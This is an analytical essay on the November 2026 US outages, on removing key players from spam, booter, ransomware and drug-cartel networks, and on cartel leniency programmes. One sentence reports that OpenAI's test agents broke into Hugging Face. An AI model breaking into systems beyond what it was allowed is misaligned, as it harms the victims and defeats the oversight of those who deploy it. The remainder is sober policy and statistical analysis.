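The failures of November 2026 involved systems that most Americans had used or heard of. NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages*, IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* and Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* report a separate explanation for each failure, none of them an attack.

| November | Organisation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
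| 12–14 | Microsoft 365 (email and office software) | A dormant software defect |
| 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A flood of data linked to a new router |
| 13–14 | Workday (payroll software) | A test of its backup site went wrong |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 16 | United Airlines | An unspecified technology fault |
| 17 | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance on its classified network |

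A poll in Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* found that 46 per cent thought the glitches were no coincidence. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) quotes a Republican senator who said that if it was a coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world". Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was 98 per cent certain there had been no cyberattack, then passed on an unnamed expert's theory that AI programs which rewrite their own code were overwhelming older systems. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) notes that he offered no technical evidence for the theory.

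The suspicion had some basis. In July, OpenAI's test agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, as IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) recounts. The FAA had also announced a new AI tool for avoiding flight delays days before its network failed. According to AviationPros' *FAA Issues Nationwide Ground Stop*, Mullin said on the day that officials were looking for a link, but the investigation soon turned to the router.

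Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools as causes of its outage. Its *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a defect in the servers that direct traffic to its email service. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) says that Microsoft began rolling out the change responsible in July. Load tests missed the defect because they ran on older machines with fewer processor cores. On 12 November, North American demand was at its peak, about 14 per cent of capacity was down for maintenance, and an automatic system had moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, onto the same servers. Some servers froze, and the system sent their traffic to others, which then froze too. At worst, more than 80 per cent of the North American servers were not responding.

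JPMorgan, United and the NSA have said much less than Microsoft and the FAA, so the public has to take more on trust. At a congressional hearing on 18 November, the FBI's deputy director and other officials said they had found no evidence that the outages were connected or part of a coordinated cyberattack (Al-Aqidi, *America's outages expose a crisis of trust*). This doesn't prove that the outages had separate causes, but it fits the detailed accounts Microsoft and the FAA have published.

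### How often four outages fall in one week

Independent failures do not occur at even intervals. Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints, records slightly more than one large US outage a week, meaning one with more than 50,000 reports about a single company in a day (Gioino 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*). It recorded four in that week of November.

If large outages average 1.2 a week and none makes another more likely, the chance of exactly k in a week is e^−1.2 × 1.2^k ÷ k!. That gives 30 per cent for none, 36 per cent for one, 22 per cent for two and 9 per cent for three, which leaves 3.4 per cent for four or more. The chance of at least one such week in a year is 83 per cent. An alarm that sounded whenever four or more large outages happened in the same week would go off nearly twice a year on average, even if nobody was behind them.

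The ground stop was much rarer, only the third nationwide one in 25 years. But whichever week it fell in, the chance of three or more other large outages in the same week is about 12 per cent, which is unusual but not extraordinary.

The assumption that outages are independent isn't quite right, however. Downdetector recorded two weeks in the past year with more than four large outages, while the same calculation predicts fewer than one such week every two years. Large outages seem to cluster somewhat more than they would by chance. There are ordinary reasons for this, such as heavy use at Christmas, which was one of the two weeks, or a failure at a cloud provider that many companies share.

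Senator Mark Warner has suggested another shared cause. AI tools now find software flaws faster than companies can fix them, so organisations are rushing out patches that sometimes break things. If he is right, the outages share a structural cause and have no culprit. His explanation is plausible for the NSA's failure, which Al-Aqidi attributes to a software patch, but less convincing for Microsoft, whose defect dated from July, or for the FAA, whose contractor was replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable.

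Sellers (2026), in *FAA, NSA, Banks, Apple Pay, Outages*, reached a more alarming result. He counted nine significant outages in the six days, and no more than two in any six-day period he identified in the previous 90 days. He sensibly counted each underlying fault once, however many services it affected. But he chose his categories after the event, when reporters were already looking for outages. Sign-in trouble at the hotel chain Marriott made his list, though it might not have made the news in a quiet week. A viral list of 13 failures was less reliable, because four of its entries rested only on customers' complaints. Two of those four were Bank of America and U.S. Bank, which said their systems were running normally. NDTV Profit suggests that their customers may have had trouble with payments to or from Chase.

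In *All Those Glitches and the Law of Truly Large Numbers*, a blogger writing as econjared defends coincidence as an explanation because almost anything will happen given enough opportunities. He then treats the remaining probability as the chance that a rogue actor was responsible. That doesn't follow, because the calculation shows only that the number of outages is weak evidence of a plot. A saboteur could also cause four outages in a week, and examining the machines is the way to find out whether one did.

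### The router in Arkansas

Engineers have examined the machines at the FAA, but officials still disagree about who was at fault. The FAA's contractor, L3Harris, was installing a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. According to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*, FAA head Bryan Bedford testified that a first attempt in October had failed. On 13 November a technician tried again, unaware of a fault in the main fibre-optic line. He had trouble configuring the router but "forced it through", and messages flooded the network over a backup copper line.

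The flood reached about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and made communications and radar data unreliable at 17 of the FAA's 22 high-altitude control centres. Departures stopped across the country for more than four hours. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the network stabilised once L3Harris blocked the El Dorado site and another in Texas. The FAA then disabled the function involved on more than 60 other routers. Blocking the two sites worked before anyone had established the root cause. A targeted shutdown can be useful even when its target has no intentions.

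L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router and says it has asked the manufacturer for new software. The manufacturer's owner, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, says the device worked as the installer had configured it. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise also told the Associated Press it had received no such request. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy calls the failure the vendor's error but admits that the FAA's oversight was inadequate. He has also nearly doubled his funding request to modernise the system, to $50 billion, so it helps him to blame ageing equipment as well as a careless contractor, though both explanations may be true.

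The technician is a poor candidate for punishment. WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress* describes him as an experienced Air Force veteran who had done the same work many times, and reports that workers had installed the same type of router at least 68 times without trouble. Bedford said the failure exposed a flaw in the network's design, which Reason would call a latent condition. In 2009, a technician from Harris, which later merged into L3Harris, also misconfigured a router and delayed 820 flights.

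If L3Harris's managers lied about tests, they are culprits, and a penalty could make other contractors more honest even if the design flaw caused most of the damage. Nobody has established that they lied. On 2 December Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate the company and audit the FAA's oversight of it. In his memo, quoted in ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026), he cites "potential misrepresentations" about testing, installation and monitoring. Duffy says the company withheld its network logs, while L3Harris says FAA officials began reading them on 14 November. As of 1 December the FAA had not been able to interview the technician, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*.

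Removing the contractor would be riskier than fining it. L3Harris owns and runs the network. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Duffy, despite his complaints, told senators that changing contractors could introduce more risk. He is considering paying another company to monitor L3Harris.

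## Removing key actors: spam networks and Mexican drug cartels

Police who want to break up a criminal network hope to find someone as hard to replace as L3Harris is for the FAA. Sometimes they do. In November 2008, two firms disconnected a single company in California from the internet, and the world's spam fell by more than half overnight. But Mexican forces have been capturing and killing drug cartel leaders for about 20 years, and the cartels still operate.

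### Finding the key player

Criminal networks may have keystone actors, just as RealPage may have been one in the rental market. In *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted: The Key Player*, Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006) showed how to find the key player, the person whose removal would reduce a group's total activity the most. In their model, people do more of an activity when their contacts do more of it. For example, a burglar steals more if he knows a busy dealer in stolen goods.

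Suppose each person's activity is 1 plus 0.2 times the combined activity of his neighbours. Five people form a star, in which one man at the centre knows the other four and they know only him. If c is his activity and e is the activity of each of the others, then

c = 1 + 0.2 × 4e

e = 1 + 0.2 × c

This gives an activity level of 2.14 for the centre and 1.43 for each of the other four, or 7.86 in total. If police remove the centre, the other four have no neighbours and each drops to 1, so the total falls to 4, a drop of 49 per cent. He accounted for only 27 per cent of the activity. The rest of the drop comes from the other four, who do less without him.

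Suppose instead that five people form a ring, where each knows the person on either side. Each person's activity is 1.67, and the total of 8.33 is higher than the star's. The ring has no centre for the police to look for, and removing any one person leaves a chain of four whose total activity is 5.79, which is 31 per cent less.

Ballester and colleagues prove that, in this kind of calculation, the fall is always b² ÷ m, where b is the person's activity and m is the part of it that starts with him, meaning his initial 1 plus whatever comes back to him through his neighbours. For the centre of the star, the fall is 2.14² ÷ 1.19, or 3.86.

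The key player, the person whose removal reduces total activity most, isn't always the most active. In an example with 11 people, one man links two close-knit groups of five and knows two people in each. He accounts for about 9 per cent of total activity, less than any of his four contacts. Removing him cuts the total by 41.67, while removing one of the contacts cuts it by 40.33. But if people influence each other half as strongly (0.1 instead of 0.2), a contact becomes the better target. Even at the higher strength, the best pair to remove is one contact from each group, so police planning two arrests would be wrong to start with the best single target.

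Real investigators don't know these numbers, and their map of the network may be wrong. *The Game is the Game* (2025) observes that researchers broadly agree that criminal networks have key players, but agree less on who they are or how often people change position.

### What happens when someone takes over

The model also leaves out replacement. Ballester and colleagues mention a version in which people can leave the network, but nobody joins it to fill a gap.

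That omission can reverse the ranking. Suppose someone replaces the man at the centre of the star after four weeks, and activity returns at once to its old level. Over a year, the arrest has reduced activity by less than 4 per cent. Removing one of the outer four reduces activity by only 25 per cent, but if he is the group's only competent forger and nobody replaces him, that reduction lasts all year, which makes him a much better target. A group of AI agents might replace a lost coordinator within seconds.

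Police therefore need to know how scarce a role is as well as how central it is. Computer crime offers unusually good evidence on this, because researchers can count spam or attacks daily before and after a takedown.

### McColo and the return of spam

In 2008 most spam came from botnets, networks of ordinary computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. The infected computers were all over the world, but servers at one Californian hosting company, McColo, controlled six major botnets. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that complaints about McColo had been ineffective. On 11 November, the two firms that connected McColo to the internet cut it off after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation.

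According to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009), these servers had controlled more than 75 per cent of the world's spam. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60 per cent, though others reported falls of anything from 5 to 90 per cent. Clayton's figures help explain the disagreement. He studied seven weeks of email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Genuine email hardly changed, while spam dropped sharply. Messages to addresses that did not exist dropped most, from as many as 900,000 on some days to about 50,000. A company that discarded such messages before counting would have seen a smaller fall.

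The computers were still infected, however. When McColo regained a connection through another network for a few hours, Spamhaus saw them sending spam again. Botnet owners only had to connect them to new control servers. According to Google figures cited by Virus Bulletin, spam began to rise after two weeks and was back to its old level in four months. eWeek reports that another company, MessageLabs, dated the recovery to February, and that Google thought spammers were changing their methods so that a similar shutdown couldn't stop them again.

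If spam fell by 60 per cent and climbed back steadily over four months, the disconnection prevented a little more than one month's worth of spam. That's a good result from two companies dropping a customer, but the disconnection did not put the spammers out of business.

### The banks that took the money

Spammers need buyers who can pay them. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) collected almost a billion links from spam over three months in 2010. They followed the links to shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software, and made purchases there. For 76 of the purchases, they could see which bank had received the money.

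| What the shops needed | Largest suppliers | Cost of replacing them |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | One registrar, almost 40% | Under $1 per address in bulk |
| Web servers | One company, just over 10% | From about $30 a month |
| Card payments | Three banks, over 95% | Set-up fees, background checks and a wait of days or longer |

The registrar with 40 per cent was replaceable, since there were about 900 others. Banks were harder to replace. There are thousands of them, but few would knowingly handle payments this risky, and only Visa and Mastercard reached most Western customers. Levchenko and colleagues therefore recommended targeting the payments.

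From November 2011, brand owners bought goods from the shops, traced the account that received the money and complained to the card network. The account usually disappeared within a month. Further test purchases from 40 sales operations over about two years show how the sellers responded.

| Next purchase after an account went dead | No complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
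|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Most sellers found another bank, and complaints made them only slightly more likely to stop altogether. But moving was expensive, because banks hold back part of a risky merchant's takings as security, and a seller who lost his account often lost more than $1 million with it.

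Complaints did the most damage to sellers of pirated software. One large manufacturer pursued all of them, then each new account they opened, so a bank that took them on could expect trouble within weeks. Several operations told their salesmen they were closing. Two survived by dropping that manufacturer's programs, which left it no grounds to complain. Drug sellers disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries. Some asked new customers for photo identification to catch test buyers, which also drove away real customers.

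Three banks were a bottleneck in 2010, but the test purchases eventually went through 30 different banks, so the bottleneck lasted only as long as someone kept closing the alternatives.

### Attacks for $10 a month

Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock a victim offline by flooding their connection with traffic. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and many of the victims seem to be people playing online games. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) estimated how police action affected the number of attacks. They counted weekly attacks with decoy machines that criminals had unwittingly used to relay traffic, and modelled the normal trend and seasonal variation from June 2016 to April 2019. In five periods, the number of attacks was clearly lower than the model predicted.

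| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hackers' forum, closes its booter market (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences a man over the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Court gives one of the Mirai botnet's three authors a further sentence, alongside other actions (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
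| FBI arrests three operators and seizes 15 web addresses (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues had no control group, and they found the dips in attacks before matching them to events. Police acted so often that some dip was likely to follow a police action by chance. But differences between countries make a coincidence less likely. The Webstresser arrests had no significant effect on attacks in Russia, which rarely hands over suspects. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, rose by 146 per cent, presumably in revenge.

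The FBI's operation shows how replacement works in a market. It closed two of the three dominant booters, and the third eventually held about 60 per cent of the recovering market. Some new sites appeared within days but soon vanished. The attack counts that sites reported did not start rising again until March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. Deterrence may explain part of the fall in attacks, since customers also read about the arrests.

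Later operations achieved less. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* reports that a wave of takedowns in December 2022 cut attacks by 20 to 40 per cent for about six weeks, and that another in May 2023 had almost no measurable effect. The two largest booters survived both waves.

In the slides for their study, Collier and colleagues suggest a less obvious target, the people who keep the servers running. Their work takes some skill but is tedious and earns little status. Many teenagers may want to run a booter, but few want to spend their evenings maintaining one. A server manager may therefore resemble the forger at the edge of the star.

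### LockBit, broken and back

Ransomware is software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. LockBit's owners wrote the software and ran the website where they threatened to publish stolen data. Nearly 200 partners, known as affiliates, carried out attacks and shared the takings. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) reports more than 2,500 victim organisations and more than $500 million in ransoms.

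In February 2024 the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency, Europol and ten other partners seized LockBit's servers and source code. They also used LockBit's website to expose its affiliates and reveal that it had broken its promises to protect their anonymity and to delete stolen data. LockBit restored its servers within a few days, according to Akamai's *What is LockBit Ransomware?*, but winning back affiliates who had seen their details on a police-controlled page was presumably harder.

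The operation shrank LockBit but brought no visible drop in the number of hospitals and firms under attack. Techzine's *2025 was a new record year for ransomware* reports that LockBit dropped out of the ten most active groups in 2025. The security firm NCC Group, whose figures Techzine uses, counted 7,874 ransomware attacks that year, 50 per cent more than in 2024. Qilin, which also works through affiliates, led with 1,022.

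LockBit has at least partly recovered from the operation, so SC Media overstated the result when it wrote in July 2026 that the operation had "successfully dismantled" the group. More than 110 victims appeared on a new LockBit site in December 2025, but LeMagIT's *Ransomware : comment LockBit met en scène son retour* (2026) found that only 48 were new. The rest came from old leaks or had already appeared on other groups' sites. Judging by the stolen files, LockBit had apparently saved up several months of attacks to make its return look impressive. The recovery became more convincing in the first quarter of 2026, when LockBit accounted for 163 of the 2,122 victims listed on all such sites, or nearly 8 per cent, according to figures from the security firm Check Point in ITWeb's *Q1 2026 ransomware report* (2026).

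It then faded again. IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026) counted 26 and 33 claims in two consecutive weeks of June, but only four to ten a week from early August. The public tracker RansomLook's *Lockbit5* showed a similar rate on 22 August, with 18 posts in 30 days. Criminals write these claims themselves, partly to frighten victims into paying, so the counts are rough. They still suggest that the police badly damaged the group but did not destroy it.

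According to Check Point, as reported by ITWeb, police pressure in the wider market scatters the smaller groups, and the stronger ones absorb their affiliates. In early 2026 the ten largest groups accounted for 71 per cent of victims. Affiliates know how to break into a company, and they can work for any group that offers them software and a share of the proceeds. If Check Point is right, LockBit's owners were central but not very hard to replace.

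### When the target is a cartel leader

Shutting down a spammer's server disrupts his work briefly, but removing a cartel's leader may lead people to kill each other over his job or territory.

In 2006, the Mexican government began a policy of capturing or killing cartel leaders. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (2015), by Gabriela Calderón and three co-authors, compares places where this happened with others where violence had previously followed a similar path, sometimes combining several places to create a match. Cartel-related killings rose after a leader's removal, mostly in the first six months. Killings among the rest of the population also rose, and for longer. Removing a lieutenant increased violence only in places on drug-trafficking routes.

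Melissa Dell's *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (2015) used close mayoral elections to study how crackdowns affect violence. The PAN, the party of the president who had begun the campaign against traffickers, was more willing than its rivals to crack down on them. Dell compared towns where a PAN candidate had barely won with towns where one had barely lost, which should be alike in most other ways because a few votes decided who governed them. Drug-related violence increased substantially after the narrow PAN victories. The evidence suggested that rival traffickers moved in after a crackdown weakened the gang that controlled the town. Dell also modelled the roads to the US border as a network and found that PAN victories diverted drugs onto other routes and increased violence along them.

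In 2011 Alejandro Poiré, then the Mexican government's security spokesman, and María Teresa Martínez argued in the magazine *Nexos* that removing cartel leaders does not multiply violence. They cited the case of Ignacio Coronel, a Sinaloa cartel leader whom soldiers had killed in 2010. Their general point about causation was reasonable, because a government is most likely to go after leaders where violence is already getting worse. Killings would then increase after a raid even if the raid had no effect.

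Calderón and her colleagues chose their comparisons to deal with that problem and probably removed much of it, but they could not account for things that only insiders knew. For example, a leader may be easier to catch because his deputies have already turned on him, in which case the split would have caused both the arrest and the killings. Dell's design avoids this difficulty, since traffickers' quarrels don't decide which candidate wins by a handful of votes. But she measured the effect of a mayor's party, not of losing a boss. Together, the two studies are good evidence that weakening a cartel often increases violence for some months, but much weaker evidence about the effect over ten years.

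Coronel's death also shows how hard the long-run effects are to trace. Ekonomist's *Uyuşturucu baronu CJNG elebaşı El Mencho kimdir?* says that his death and the later break-up of the Milenio cartel gave Nemesio Oseguera, known as El Mencho, his chance to found the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. InSight Crime's *Jalisco Cartel New Generation (CJNG)* (2026) likewise says the cartel emerged from Milenio after a series of killings, arrests and internal splits. But The Telegraph India's *Mexico military kills CJNG chief ‘El Mencho’ in US-backed raid* dates its founding to around 2009, when Coronel was still alive, so his death can't be the whole explanation. Even so, the government's removal of some traffickers seems to have helped a more dangerous one rise, an effect that a count of the following year's murders would not include.

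### Three ways removals lead to violence

Deputies may fight over the succession. Cartels can't hold a vote that the losers will respect, or take a dispute to court, so a deputy who wants the top job may have to show that he can defeat the others. *Will the killing of ‘El Mencho’ set off turf wars and narco-terrorism* (Lister and Correa, 2026) attributes the war inside the Sinaloa cartel partly to the lack of a clear heir. Its former leaders, Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán and Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada, are both in American custody, and Guzmán's sons are fighting a faction loyal to Zambada.

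After American agents arrested Zambada in July 2024, he said one of Guzmán's sons had kidnapped him and flown him across the border. If that is true, his followers had a betrayal to avenge as well as a leader to replace, so the war that followed is weaker evidence of what arrests alone do.

A cartel can also splinter. Local commanders may stay loyal because they fear the leader or profit from his protection, and both reasons weaken once he is gone. A false belief that he is gone can sometimes be enough. Lister and Correa recount that about four years before Oseguera's death, the Mezcales, a Jalisco faction in the state of Colima, broke away because they thought he had died, and weeks of violence followed.

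Rivals may also attack, as they did in the towns Dell studied. Oseguera himself used the disarray in Sinaloa to expand, and allied with one side to deepen the split.

Continuing demand makes all three worse. Americans keep buying drugs after a cartel leader is arrested, so the route the leader controlled is still worth a fortune to whoever takes it next. Spammers also have continuing demand, but a new spammer can reach it without seizing anyone's territory.

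### After El Mencho

In February 2026 Mexican special forces, with help from American intelligence, raided the town of Tapalpa and fatally wounded Oseguera. Within hours of the news, gunmen were burning vehicles and blocking highways in nearly a dozen states.

Many experts expected worse. The Telegraph India quotes a former American drug enforcement official who thought fighting between factions could last for years. Oseguera's son was in an American prison and two of his brothers were in Mexican jails. The security expert David Saucedo told Lister and Correa that the line of succession was broken and that four commanders might go to war over the leadership, though they might also negotiate.

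They seem to have negotiated, or at least not to have fought on the scale people feared. In June Mexico's security secretary, Omar García Harfuch, said that the cartel still had its regional leaders (Corona, 2026, *SSPC detecta vínculo de "El Mencho" con facción "Los Chapitos"*). In October *¿Qué pasó con el CJNG tras la muerte de ‘El Mencho’?* (Alcántara Contreras, 2026) reported an American assessment that the cartel had avoided an internal split. *¿Qué tanto influye la muerte de "Mencho" en la reducción de violencia* (Yberry, 2026) says that crime in Jalisco fell as the cartel reorganised.

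None of this is strong evidence. Yberry writes for Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, and García Harfuch belongs to the government that ordered the raid. García Harfuch also survived an attack in 2020 that Ekonomist says people attribute to Oseguera. But Calderón and her colleagues found that most of the cartel killings came in the first six months after a removal. That period has passed, and the predicted war between factions does not seem to have broken out. Their result is an average over many removals, so one quiet succession doesn't refute it.

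A quiet succession is also only a partial success. If the commanders kept their posts and agreed on a leader, fewer people died, but the government still faced much the same cartel. InSight Crime, which updated its profile of the cartel in October, expects it to keep expanding.

García Harfuch described Oseguera as the direct link to Los Chapitos, the Sinaloa faction led by Guzmán's sons. If he was, he resembled the man in the 11-person example who connected two groups. His death in the raid may have weakened the alliance even if each side carried on as before, but nobody has yet shown that it did.

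### Scarce roles, fast replacements and rivals

| Actor removed | Scarcity of the role | Replacement | What rivals did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo | Low, since other firms could host the servers | Four months for spam to recover | No known attacks on each other |
| A spam seller's bank | High, since few banks would take the risk | Usually another bank, at a high cost | Faced the same complaints |
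| Two of the three largest booters | Fairly low | About ten weeks for attacks to recover | The third took about 60% of the market |
| LockBit | Moderate, since affiliates had other groups to join | Servers in days, affiliates much more slowly | Other groups grew |
| Zambada | High, if only he could keep the factions together | No agreed successor | Factions fought, and Jalisco expanded |
| Oseguera | Apparently lower than experts thought | Commanders stayed in place | No reported split by October 2026 |

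Removing an actor who is hard to replace is not always useful. When such an actor supplied something every spammer needed, its loss slowed them all down and nobody got hurt. But a cartel leader may be hard to replace because he keeps his own commanders from fighting each other. In that case, removing him ends that restraint, while the drugs, guns and customers remain.

Ballester and colleagues' measure can't show this because it adds up only one kind of activity. Police using it might target Zambada if they counted drug shipments but leave him alone if they counted murders.

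Arresting cartel leaders is still correct in the sense that they did the harm, and over many years it may also be useful in ways that murder statistics don't capture. Oseguera's men shot down an army helicopter in 2015, and a state that never arrests such people is in effect letting them govern. But a government that expects a fight over the succession can send forces before the arrest to protect the towns that rivals are likely to attack. Dell's results suggest that those towns include some on other smuggling routes, well away from the leader's home.

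The timing of removals also matters. The FBI seized 15 web addresses at once, and the software manufacturer went after every seller it could find, so customers had fewer places to go. Mexico and the United States had locked up Oseguera's son and brothers years before they found him. Removing the likely successors first makes sense against a booter, but in a cartel it may also remove the one heir whom all the commanders would have accepted.

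## Deterring a group: cartel leniency and Boston's Operation Ceasefire

Arresting a drug cartel's leader leaves his deputies with the same incentives he had. A credible threat can change those incentives before anyone takes his place. Competition authorities offer immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel who confesses, which gives each firm a reason to betray the others. In 1996, Boston authorities warned street gangs that if one member shot someone, they would go after the whole gang, so members had a reason to restrain each other.

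### Certainty and severity

Criminologists had long held that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. In *Deterrence*, one of his reviews of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin narrows this to the certainty of being caught, whatever consequences follow. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarizes a 2013 review by Nagin, calls that certainty "vastly more powerful" than the punishment. A burglar who doesn't expect to be caught has little reason to care whether the sentence is two years or ten.

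Price fixing differs from burglary because a firm cannot do it alone. Each member of a cartel has to trust the others, and leniency programmes are designed to undermine that trust.

### What a confession is worth

Suppose two firms fix prices. Each earns 10 per period while both keep to the agreement and 4 per period if they compete. A firm that cheats by undercutting its partner earns 18 in that period, but the partner never trusts it again and they compete from then on. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to next period's profit compared with this period's. Collusion lasts if

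10 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 4δ ÷ (1 − δ)

which holds when δ is at least 8 ÷ 14, or 0.57. Less patient firms take the 18.

Now suppose the authorities have a 10 per cent chance of catching the cartel in any period and fine each firm 20, so the expected fine is 2. If caught, the firms pay and then resume colluding. Colluding is now worth 8 per period. A firm that cheats still risks the fine because it was in the cartel until then, so it expects 16. The threshold rises to 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67.

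If a cheater can also confess and pay no fine, it keeps the full 18, and the threshold rises to 10 ÷ 14, or 0.71. A firm with a δ of 0.69 would keep colluding despite the risk of a fine, but would confess if that spared it the fine.

Leniency can also be too generous. Motta and Polo (2003), in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, show that reduced fines make enforcement more effective but also make collusion cheaper. In their model, the first effect is stronger under the best policy, but a careless policy can do worse. An example could be a policy that also halves the fine for every firm that confesses after the authorities catch the cartel.

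| Policy | Colluding, per period | Cheating, first period | Collusion lasts if δ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fines | 10 | 18 | 0.57 |
| Expected fine of 2 | 8 | 16 | 0.67 |
| The same, but a cheater who confesses pays nothing | 8 | 18 | 0.71 |
| The same, but firms that confess once caught pay half | 9 | 18 | 0.64 |

The plain fine would deter a firm with a δ of 0.65, but the most generous programme would not. The US Department of Justice avoids this problem by granting leniency to only one company per conspiracy. A company that applies second, even by a few hours, doesn't qualify.

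The example makes cartels look more stable than they probably are. Collusion would be harder to sustain if a fine sometimes ended the cartel, or if the partner eventually forgave a cheater. The example also treats certainty and severity as interchangeable, since a 5 per cent chance of a fine of 40 has the same expected cost as a 10 per cent chance of a fine of 20.

That changes once a firm worries that its partner might confess. If it puts the chance of that at 5 per cent in any period, a fine of 20 has an expected cost of 1, while a fine of 200 has an expected cost of 10, the firm's entire profit from colluding. In a laboratory experiment by Le Coq, Spagnolo and colleagues, the size of the fine was the main deterrent when the first to report got immunity. A high fine had a strong effect even when the authorities had no chance of discovering the cartel themselves. Without leniency, the chance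 of detection mattered more. So Nagin's conclusion needs qualifying for crimes that require partners, because a partner who might confess adds to the risk of being caught.

### What happened after 1993

The United States had offered leniency since 1978 but made the offer much more attractive in August 1993. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, examined every cartel indictment between 1985 and 2005, a little more than 200 cases. He estimated how the number of cartels discovered changed after the reform, allowing for the state of the economy, the Justice Department's budget and the level of fines. Discoveries jumped right after the reform, then fell to roughly their earlier level. Miller took the jump as a sign of better detection and the fall as a sign that fewer cartels were forming.

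An invented example shows why he could draw that conclusion without seeing the undiscovered cartels. Suppose 20 cartels form each year, and each year 10 per cent of existing cartels are caught and another 10 per cent collapse on their own. The number of cartels settles at 100, with ten discoveries a year. If leniency then doubles the share caught to 20 per cent, discoveries jump to 20 in the first year and decline as the number of cartels shrinks. If 20 new cartels still form every year, discoveries settle at about 13 a year. They fall back to ten only if the number of new cartels drops to 15 a year.

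The same pattern could also appear without successful deterrence. Suppose 20 cartels still form each year, but after a few years firms learn to hide better, or the authorities stop looking for cartels that nobody reports. The detection rate drops back to 10 per cent and discoveries return to ten a year, with as many cartels as before. We therefore can't tell from case counts alone whether deterrence has worked.

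How long cartels last is another clue to whether leniency works. When a leniency program starts, the least stable cartels should collapse at once, leaving unusually durable ones for the authorities to find. Later, if the program works, detected cartels should be shorter-lived. Borrell, García and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Cartel destabilization effect of leniency programs* by comparing cartels punished by the European Commission, which introduced leniency in 1996, with those punished by Spain, which did so in 2008. The duration of detected cartels roughly doubled in the short run and halved in the long run.

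This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because each jurisdiction is a check on the other. But the data end in 2018, so any Spanish cartel in them that formed after the 2008 reform can have lasted at most ten years, which may explain some of the apparent shortening. Borrell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether leniency has made the most committed cartels, the ones still undetected, more stable.

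A longer American record gives less support to leniency. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) collected 524 cartels that the Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and analysed 247 of them in detail. Cartels were no more likely to break up after the 1993 reform. Fewer seem to have formed, but the estimated drop was not statistically significant. Levenstein and Suslow suggest that successful cases against large international cartels may have drawn staff away from the small local ones that prosecutors used to pursue.

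### Do firms really race to confess?

Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, found that firms in European cartels were rather slow to apply for leniency, although officials like to describe it as a race to the authority's door. Of 338 applications in cases decided between 1996 and 2014, 54 per cent came after the Commission had opened an investigation. For the United States, he cites an estimate of 80 to 90 per cent. Applications within the same European cartel were on average about 32 weeks apart. Many firms confessed because they had been caught, which helps prosecutors but doesn't uncover the cartel.

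But the terms of the offer mattered. In 2002 the Commission guaranteed full immunity to the first firm that came forward with evidence before an investigation began. The share of detected cartels in which a firm came forward this early then nearly tripled from 24 per cent.

Zhou also found that investigating one cartel helped to expose others. Many firms fixed prices in several markets, with overlapping partners. Of 176 leniency applications from such cartels, 78 came within six months of a raid on another cartel that shared at least one member. A firm whose partner has just been raided has good reason to wonder what else that partner will tell investigators. Measuring only prices or fines in the raided market would miss this benefit of pursuing particular culprits.

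### Why applications fell

Leniency applications then fell by 65 per cent between 2015 and 2021 across 51 jurisdictions, according to *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a paper for the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Later OECD figures, which exclude the United States, show that applications rose by 23 per cent in 2022 and 58 per cent in 2023, then fell by 20 per cent in 2024. Taken together, the yearly changes leave applications in 2024 a little over a third below their 2015 level.

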